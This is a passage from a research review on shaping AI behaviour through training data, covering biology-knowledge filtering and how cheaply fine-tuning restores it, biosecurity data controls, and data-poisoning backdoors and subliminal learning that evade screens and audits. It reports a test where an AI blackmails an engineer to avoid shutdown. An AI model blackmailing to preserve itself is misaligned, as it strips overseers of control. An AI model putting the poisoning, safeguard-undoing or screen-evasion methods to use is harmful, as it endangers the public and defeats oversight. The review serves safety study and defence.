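The most favourable results at large scale come from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental versions of Claude on documents about the company's constitution for its models and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. In their main test, where the AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement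 learning used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's used only reasoning tasks. The two results may therefore be compatible, because the documents' effect could fade unless later training encourages similar behaviour.

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so frontier models are already trained on text added to shape their behaviour. How much this text contributes is unclear, because the company changed its chat examples and reinforcement-learning tasks over the same period, and all the figures are its own. Ordinary fine-tuning data was also very effective. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

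Kutasov and colleagues did not compare any of this with removing text about misaligned AI. The evidence that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones therefore still comes only from models with 6.9 billion parameters or fewer.

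## Tests of whether removed knowledge can be restored

Most experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge test the models as their developers left them. To find out whether the protection lasts, researchers have to try to restore the knowledge, either by training the model further or by giving it documents while it is in use. Further training has to be done only once and can cover a whole subject, whereas a user who relies on documents has to find the right one for each question.

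### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the biology papers collected by WMDP's creators, which they had also used to build their blocklist. Each run lasted about 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens. They did four runs for each model, two that updated all the parameters and two that trained only a LoRA adapter. None of the earlier studies they reviewed had attacked a model with as many steps or as many different examples.

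The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards, such as circuit breaking. Earlier work had shown that several hundred fine-tuning steps, and sometimes a few dozen, were enough to undo such safeguards.

Circuit breaking also failed without an attack. When the team fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models soon began answering biothreat questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles can hardly have taught the circuit-broken models virology, so they must have retained the knowledge all along. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could remove a post-training safeguard without noticing.

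The circuit-broken models sometimes resisted attack better than the filtered ones, giving away less when the prompt included 16 sample questions with their answers. Another attack, which directly altered the models' internal activity, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but left their cloze scores low. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

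Combining filtering with circuit breaking made both of these attacks less effective. Against fine-tuning, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped slightly at most. Mixing false biology papers into the training data seemed to slow relearning a little, but not enough to recommend the method.

### Why a durable safeguard can still cost under $100 to undo

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside collaborators, estimates the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The four runs together took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one run that changes all the parameters needs roughly 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The study concludes that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for less than $100.

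The number of operations gives a similar answer. Training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about

$$6ND = 6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. At the rate and price that the AISI study uses for its own experiments, this would take a little over 10 hours on an H100, a slightly older chip, and cost about $42.

The estimate assumes that the attack had fully succeeded by the end of the run, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps as the amount of training their models resisted. If the attack was still incomplete at that point, the true cost would be higher, but three times as much training would cost only about $150.

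The filter can be both durable and cheap to undo because it is durable only compared with other safeguards, which are extremely weak. At the same price per step, undoing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps costs 50 cents, and undoing a filter that lasts 100 times longer costs $50. Such a filter is a real technical advance, but the attacker has to process only about 0.06% as many tokens as the developer used to train the model.

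A filter like this would still stop someone who downloads a model and only asks it questions, and its effect would survive the ordinary fine-tuning that removes other safeguards. Someone who already knows how to fine-tune a model and has the right data could get around it.

### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether removed knowledge can be restored by supplying it in the prompt. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biothreat-related paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The models answered them once with the abstracts and once without.

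The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model of this size needs about $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations to process a 300-token abstract, or one three-millionth of what the fine-tuning run took. Nearly all the effort goes into finding the right document.

This exam mostly tests reading comprehension. Someone working on a weapon would have to combine several papers, notice what they leave out and adapt the methods to the equipment at hand. A model with no background in the subject might do this worse than an unfiltered model with the same papers, but the exam doesn't test this. So the result shows that a filtered model can use dangerous information, but not how much the model would help with a long task.

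Circuit-broken models often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the subject. Combining it with filtering therefore helps because filtering alone doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The combination presumably also makes the model useless to a biologist who wants help reading a paper on the subject.

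None of the models, including those with both safeguards, resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Combining the safeguards is therefore more useful on a hosted model than on an open one, because users of a hosted model can supply documents but usually cannot retrain it freely.

### Protein models trained without viruses

The AISI study goes further than *Deep Ignorance* in covering several model sizes, with an unfiltered counterpart for each. It tests protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a sequence. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, among other things. They are much smaller than chatbots, and developers usually publish the weights. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers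 have cited filtering to justify publishing the weights.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They defined a series of exclusion sets, each contained in the one before:

- all viral proteins and close relatives of them in other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans
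- proteins from pathogens of concern
- influenza A proteins

They filtered with the four widest sets and used the two narrowest only to test the results.

Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and hardly affected their performance on others. Wider filters worsened viral prediction more, but not in proportion to the amount of data they removed. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the filter for human-infecting viruses (4.8% of the data instead of 0.11%), but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

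The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it had in language models. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23. The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but it is encouraging that the same pattern appeared in such a different kind of model.

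The losses behind the average were very uneven across virus families. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in sequence prediction at 3 billion parameters. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse. Its score fell by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for influenza's family.

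This is probably because the unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences far better than sequences from any other viral family, so their performance there could fall further. The average is therefore a poor guide to safety. A developer who saw only the overall drop of 0.124 might believe that the filter had made the model much worse at predicting influenza mutations, when it had made almost no difference.

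### The cost of recovery at each size

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. They counted an ability as recovered when the model scored as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Because they tested the models only at intervals, they report the compute required as a range. The table gives the compute in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations) and in dollars, at the study's rate of $4 per H100-hour.

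| Parameters | Sequence prediction | Cost | Mutation effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

Restoring the knowledge took less than half a per cent of the pretraining compute, even in the most expensive case. The figures for sequence prediction also come from one of the slowest groups to recover, viruses that infect bacteria and viruses of unclassified families. The proteins that a safety filter is meant to remove were among the cheapest to restore. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on proteins from pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or roughly $4 to $6. Performance on influenza A and other human-infecting viruses had already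 recovered at the first test, for $2 or less.

The restored ability was also usable. After training on laboratory measurements of mutations, the largest recovered model performed almost exactly as well on viral proteins as the unfiltered model with the same extra training. Recovery made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but at 650 million parameters this loss was less than a tenth of the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning had closed.

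An attacker may not need viral data to recover part of the ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead, so the recovery was partial. Still, developers can't rule out that fine-tuning on harmless data will restore some of the missing ability.

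The study does not test whether someone could restore the removed knowledge by supplying viral sequences when using the model. Some protein models can look up related sequences while making a prediction, and the researchers suspect that filtering would be less effective for these models.

### Whether larger models need more retraining

The AISI study reports that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover sequence prediction, and that this contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford on language models. If the share does rise with model size, filtering would become more protective as models grow.

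It may come from the way the two teams scaled their models. The AISI study gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Suppose the tokens needed for recovery, $T$, grow with the number of parameters as $N^{\gamma}$. If the amount of pretraining data $D$ is fixed, then

$$\frac{T}{D} \propto N^{\gamma}$$

and the share rises with size. If $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, then

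$$\frac{T}{D} \propto N^{\gamma - 1}$$

and the share falls whenever $\gamma$ is less than 1. The same underlying trend would then produce both results.

The protein figures fit this reading. The data needed for recovery, converted to tokens, was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion at 150 million parameters, 1.1 to 1.2 billion at 650 million, and 0.9 to 1.5 billion at 3 billion. It grew more slowly than model size. The last two ranges overlap, so the evidence for a rising share comes mainly from the smaller sizes. The teams also used different data and kinds of model, and either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

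Either way, recovery gets more expensive in absolute terms as models grow, because each token takes more operations. A model with 300 billion parameters is about 43 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If it needed the same 305 million tokens, an attack that costs $50 on the smaller model would cost about $2,200. The cost would rise to about $14,000 if $\gamma$ were 0.5 and about $95,000 if $\gamma$ were 1. These figures are guesses, since a model of this size is well beyond those tested. They suggest that scale could put the attack out of reach of a hobbyist, but hardly of a company or a government.

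### Evo 2 and the missing comparison

Evo 2, the DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, is a more realistic test because scientists use it. Two teams fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version in 2025, and both improved its performance on viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests. They first fine-tuned Evo 2 on some species of a viral genus and tested it on a held-back species. After 0.72 hours of fine-tuning on an H100, about $3 at the AISI study's price, it predicted the new species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining.

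Training generalized much less well to more distantly related viruses. When the team held back a whole genus from one family, 1,000 steps of training on the family's other genera reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on the held-out genus by about 20%. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of the virus of interest.

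Fine-tuning for 28.9 hours, at a cost of about $116, improved the model's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses. Their agreement with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, approaching the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained with viral data. Wei and colleagues stress that the agreement is still modest and that their results do not show a real-world threat.

The paper also claims that Evo 2 already had some of the knowledge before fine-tuning. A simple statistical model, fitted to examples with known laboratory results, predicted mutation effects from the internal activity of Evo 2 without fine-tuning, with an agreement of up to 0.159. However, the same procedure reached about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Much of the result must therefore come from the examples or general features of the text, and only the rest can reflect what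 Evo 2 learned about biology.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and, as a control, fine-tuned a separate copy on viruses that infect bacteria. On 12 human viruses that neither version was trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human viruses. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant, so this test is weak evidence that the model had learned anything general about human viruses.

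Their other test gave a clearer result. It measured how well the models could predict which mutations help SARS-CoV-2 escape the immune system, although no version of the model had seen that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8. EVEscape would therefore be more useful for this purpose, though a fine-tuned Evo 2 might be useful for a wider range of tasks.

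Black and colleagues had to reduce how much DNA the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model. They also did not test whether it could generate viral sequences. Their results could therefore understate what an attacker might recover.

Neither team could measure how much of the lost ability had come back, because nobody has published an Evo 2 trained without the filter. The share recovered is

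$$R = \frac{a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{filtered}}}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - a_{\text{filtered}}}$$

and without an unfiltered model the denominator is unknown. Take Wei and colleagues' rise from 0.034 to 0.164. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.2, fine-tuning restored 78% of the difference. If it would have scored 0.4, fine-tuning restored 36%. ESM-2 can't fill the gap, since it is a different kind of model with different training data. For the same reason, neither study can say how much the filter achieved in the first place. Both do establish that someone with the weights and public data can improve the model's performance on the excluded viruses without spending much.

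### Data and skill as the real obstacles

Computing time is probably an attacker's smallest expense. O'Brien and colleagues think, based on what WMDP cost to build, that a good fine-tuning dataset on a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. At $20,000, the data would cost 400 times as much as the $50 of computing.

That comparison may overstate the obstacle. The money spent on WMDP also paid for the test questions and two other subjects, and an attacker does not need a research-quality dataset. But truly dangerous material should be harder to find than WMDP's papers, and harder for a non-expert to judge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into a dataset relates to how much removed knowledge a model recovers.

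The data needed to restore removed knowledge to protein and DNA models is often free. The AISI study leaves the cost of finding sequences out of its estimates on the grounds that most of the relevant ones are already public. That assumption is sound for these models, so filtering their training data offers much less protection than filtering a subject whose documents are hard to obtain.

The attacker also needs to know how to run the training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that coding agents are making this easier, although it judges the misuse risk of Evo 2 to be low because better public models exist. A safeguard that depends on the attacker's lack of skill will therefore weaken over time, even if nobody finds a better attack.

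How much the remaining obstacles matter depends on the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a report from RAND, a research organisation, which finds that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-resourced groups could get around them. The same is probably true of data filtering, which most hinders people who lack both the documents and the expertise to replace them.

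### Restricting the most dangerous biological data

If data is what an attacker lacks, it makes sense to protect the data as well as filter it. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, made this argument in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She pointed out that some developers have voluntarily excluded virology data from training, but others can fine-tune the models on it as long as it is on the web. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) raised the issue in their *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, citing an appeal by more than 100 researchers to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology.

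*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for data more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

| Level | Main kinds of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with usage logs |
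| 2 | Data on how animal viruses spread between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced properties of these kinds | Advance screening of users |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer that holds the data. They would bring their code to it, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights away. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but nobody has shown that they work for very large AI training runs.

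The proposal also includes an independent Pathogen Data Board in the United States, with rules that bind private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. Scientists would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal. The government would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak. The scheme would work in the long run only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

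The main limitation is that the rules would apply only to new data. The sequences that restored the protein models and improved Evo 2 are already public, so the rules would not have prevented those results. Their value would come from controlling data from future experiments that measure how particular mutations affect a virus. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will continue to depend on large datasets, which supports the idea that control over new data will matter.

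Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities, and that sequences alone reveal much less. The AISI study gives this mixed support. When its researchers removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, which suggests that a model can't easily learn about one family from data on others. But sequences alone were enough to make mutation predictions as good as an unfiltered model's. Those predictions were only modestly good, and better measurements might improve them well beyond that. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels would have to change if future models could achieve the same improvement from sequences alone.

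Another option is to restrict access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI, a non-profit security organisation, to base access to each biological AI tool on the risk it poses. When the data left out of a tool's training is already public, restricting access is the more direct protection, because people need the model's weights to fine-tune it on that data. The drawback is that the riskiest tools would no longer be open.

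Controls on biological datasets would do less for language models, which learn much of their virology from papers that journals have already published.

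## Tests of whether screening catches poisoned training data

A filter for weapons knowledge can miss some documents and still leave a model much less capable. Screening for data poisoning has less room for error, because an attack may succeed even if only a few planted documents get past the screen. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a corpus the size of Beam's, which has 23.8 trillion tokens, and every document is 1,000 tokens long. A screen with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 238 million harmless documents, nearly a million for every planted one. The developer could delete everything flagged, but there would be too many documents for people to read to find out whether an attack had taken place.

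The developer also rarely knows what to look for. A developer can screen for virology by its technical terms, but a planted behaviour could be anything from writing insecure code to praising a politician.

### Why a large corpus gives little protection

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which in this case would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attacks did need a fixed share, growing corpora would make them impractical.

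The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the data. The documents were meant to install a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt but left its writing normal otherwise. One hundred documents did not install the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

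Adding clean data did little to dilute the poison. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. A bigger corpus may therefore help attackers, because it gives them more places to plant text and they need hardly any more poisoned examples.

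The number 250 describes how many documents have to reach the model, because the researchers did not screen the data. If $k$ documents must survive and a screen removes a share $r$ of the planted ones, the attacker has to plant

$$n = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

If $k = 250$ poisoned documents must survive screening and the screen's recall is 98%, the attacker must plant 12,500, which makes the attack much harder. But if the planted text looks no more suspicious than ordinary text, the screen removes it only at its false-positive rate. If that rate is 5%, the attacker needs to plant only about 263 documents.

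Souly and colleagues did not show a complete attack on a real model. Their largest corpus was about a ninetieth the size of Beam's, and a simple behaviour like producing gibberish may need fewer examples than a more useful one. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

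### Poison that simple screens catch

The most encouraging result for screening comes from research on protecting datasets. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tests a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained a model on it. Planted text making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens made models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters give a secret response to a secret prompt. The secret response appeared nowhere in the data, so a developer who searched for it would have found nothing.

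Yet an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every planted document as low quality. Developers normally discard low-quality web text, so many would have removed this poison without knowing it was there. However, Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise the text, and the sample they print is an obvious jumble of words. They also do not report how much ordinary text developers would lose by filtering with this classifier.

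The protection from quality filters may also be temporary. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found that unfiltered web text can work best when compute is plentiful. A developer who dropped the filters for that reason would lose a defence against crude poisoning and need a separate screen to replace it.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two common screens against older attacks on fine-tuning data. One, word counting, flags examples containing words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The other asks a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example in a dataset that used a conspicuous nonsense word as its trigger. Word counting flagged no harmless examples. The judge flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger, although some of the flagged examples were objectionable for other reasons.

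The judge needed more information to catch subtler attacks. Draganov and colleagues gave it a description of an attack built around Israeli dishes, and it found every poisoned example, while word counting found none. They also tested two attacks that encode the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies, such as the name of a flower. A judge given the attacker's codebook caught all 1,035 poisoned examples of each attack and passed all 1,035 clean ones, but a developer would not normally have the codebook.

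Some general-purpose screens do no better than chance. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studied an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients of the targeted ethnicity. The researchers tried to remove the poison by discarding the examples with the highest loss during training, which earlier researchers had proposed on the theory that models learn ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones.

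In one test, Llama-7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, while random deletion would have removed about 50%. The remaining data was about 1.04% poisoned, slightly more than before.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples were easy for the model because it had already learned to refuse harmful requests. If so, the screen fails whenever an attacker redirects a behaviour the model already has. A judge looking for refusals of harmless questions could presumably still find these examples, but the researchers did not try one.

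### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even a careful reader could miss poison that works through subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains more than three-digit numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on the remaining answers may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

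The usual explanation is that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights tends to pick up the preference when trained on those numbers. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect almost disappeared when Qwen, a model from Alibaba, was trained on numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore need a teacher closely related to the target model, which is easy to obtain if the target is built on open weights.

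Nief and colleagues found further limits to the effect in open-weight models. It was strongest for LoRA adapters of intermediate size and vanished when training updated all the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the same default instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when given none. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9% of answers.

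Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of transmitting behaviour. That may be too reassuring for hosted models, because Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with several OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. Nief and colleagues also found the effect for more animals than the original study had, once they varied the size of the adapter.

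### A hidden preference that survived 11 defences

Draganov and colleagues looked for a version of this threat that works with realistic data and across unrelated models. Their *Phantom Transfer* datasets contain short answers to everyday instructions, such as converting a temperature or listing party supplies. The model that wrote the answers had a hidden bias toward Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, but the answers do not openly mention the subject of that bias.

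The researchers fine-tuned four student models on the data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. They measured success by asking each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counting how often it named the target. Gemma 3 had written the datasets they used to test defences, so three of the four students were unrelated to the teacher. These are the averages over all four students and targets:

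| Treatment of the data | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| Clean data, no poison | 0.25% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 51% |
| Random removal of a tenth of the examples | 55.7% |
| Word counting, with a general reference dataset | 51.6% |
| Word counting, with a clean copy of the dataset as reference | 52.8% |
| Judge without knowledge of the attack | 53.3% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 47.7% |
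| Another model paraphrases every answer | 35.9% |

Random removal is a control, though the researchers count it among their 11 defences. The attack worked slightly better after random removal than with no defence, so differences of about five points are probably noise, and even the fully informed judge may have had no effect. Paraphrasing probably helped, but it left the rate far above that of models trained on clean data.

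The informed judge was told the target, the method of attack and the signs to look for, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target. It removed a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" from the United Kingdom dataset. Most of the other answers contained nothing for it to flag. If the signal consists of slight preferences in wording spread over thousands of answers, a judge that reads them one at a time is unlikely to find it.

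Four of the remaining defences look for statistical outliers among numerical representations of the examples. After each defence was applied, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. But every example in these datasets was poisoned, and outlier detection probably can't work without a clean majority for comparison. These methods still need a fair test on partly poisoned data.

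The last defence was a classifier trained on labelled examples of poison for the same four targets. It sorted new examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It reduced the Stalin attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini to zero, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The classifier was also best at recognising the Stalin examples, so screening may work once it can identify enough of the poison. However, a real developer would be unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of an undiscovered attack.

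### How much data the attacker must control

*Phantom Transfer* may be less practical than its results on fully poisoned datasets suggest. In further tests, Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned examples with clean ones and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. Adding enough trusted data should therefore weaken a hidden preference, although it may do little against a backdoor that depends on a trigger phrase.

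None of these studies shows an attack that both needs only a few hundred documents in a huge corpus and gets past a well-informed screen. Souly and colleagues needed few documents but did not try to get them past a filter. *Phantom Transfer* got past the filters, but only by poisoning a large share of a fine-tuning dataset. Current evidence does not rule out a future attack that does both.

The attacker also has limited control over the result. When Draganov and colleagues tried to promote 30 public figures, the effect varied widely. Even in the largest student, a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, 19 of the 30 figures gained less than ten percentage points. Most of these tests concern mild preferences, so they provide little evidence about whether the same method could teach a model to sabotage code or conceal its actions.

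The researchers also extended the method to backdoors, using a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned. The models learned to favour Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this.

### Auditing the finished model

If screening fails, the developer may still notice that the trained model behaves strangely. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of post-training audit on models with a hidden preference for Reagan. In the first, a tool called Petri used one language model to question the suspect model and another to score the conversation. In the second, auditors wrote the beginning of a reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. In the third and simplest, they asked the model directly about its favourite thing and its loyalties, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

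Direct questions worked best. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned Gemma 3. It was much worse at identifying the problem. It recognised an attempt to steer the model's sentiment in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the student model, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. Petri's scores barely differed between the poisoned models and the clean one.

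GPT-5 may have raised some of these alarms because the students' answers were short, rather than because of anything about Reagan. Fine-tuning had cut the answers to about 30 characters on average in one test, whereas Gemma 3 normally wrote about 500. The unpoisoned comparison model may not have been trained to answer as briefly, in which case a clean model with the same writing style would have been a better control.

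Direct questioning was much less reliable for the models with backdoors. It raised an alarm in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma 3 and 0% for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the clean model. GPT-5 never identified the backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, presumably because the questions did not contain the trigger.

Draganov and colleagues hope that methods which inspect a model's internals will do better, but results from Al Mamun and colleagues suggest caution. Al Mamun's team trained a detector on a model's internal activity, including examples in which the model refused harmless questions about men. The detector identified two older attacks with at least 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 5% to 13% when the poisoned model refused questions about the Democratic Party instead. A separate detector, which examines the weights of LoRA adapters,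 classified all ten of their poisoned adapters as safe. Inspecting internals may therefore have the same weakness as screening data, because a detector trained on known attacks can miss a new one.

### Provenance, dataset checks and audits together

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits of the finished model with checks on the whole dataset and records of each item's provenance, which covers where it came from, who or what wrote it, and any later changes. The combination is sensible, but they tested only the audits and checks, so the argument for provenance records rests on reasoning about how the attacks work.

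That reasoning is strongest for fine-tuning data. A developer usually gets such data from a limited number of contractors, public datasets and other models, and can keep a record of each. Because the attack in *Phantom Transfer* needs a large share of the data, the developer could limit how much comes from any one supplier and mix it with data from trusted sources. Records of which model wrote each example would also show where subliminal learning could occur, including cases where a model inherits an unwanted trait without any attacker.

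Provenance records offer much less protection for pretraining. The developer may know a web page's address and when it was copied, but not who wrote it or why, and an attacker could spread 250 documents across many sites. A respected source can also contain planted text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of a commonly used training corpus, which is far more than their own attack needed. Records would still be useful after someone discovered an attack, because the developer could find other material from the same source and remove it before training the next model.

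Dataset checks are worth keeping because they stop crude attacks that an audit of the trained model would probably miss. A developer can delete text containing a strange trigger without knowing what the trigger does, whereas an auditor would have to find it by chance. An auditor can, however, notice a constant preference that no single training example reveals. Still, the failures of the two methods are not independent, since the *Phantom Transfer* backdoors got past the data checks and mostly escaped the audits too.

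Developers could also train a separate small model on each supplier's data before combining the datasets, then compare its behaviour with that of a model trained on trusted data in the same style. This should take little compute, since Draganov and colleagues needed only about an hour on one H100 to fine-tune each open-weight student. Their attack, *Phantom Transfer*, often worked across model families, so a small test model might reveal a preference that would also affect the large one. The preference would be easier to detect before other data diluted it, and the developer would know which supplier to investigate. Nobody has tested this defence against *Phantom Transfer*, and it would still depend on asking the test model the right questions.

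## Filtering the fine-tuning data of Gemini and OLMo

A training mixture can give a model unwanted behaviour even when no attacker is involved. Dolci is a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers used to train the OLMo models, and its creators were trying to make the best models they could. *Predictive data debugging*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, reports that training on Dolci improved models' general performance but made them less robust to some harmful requests.

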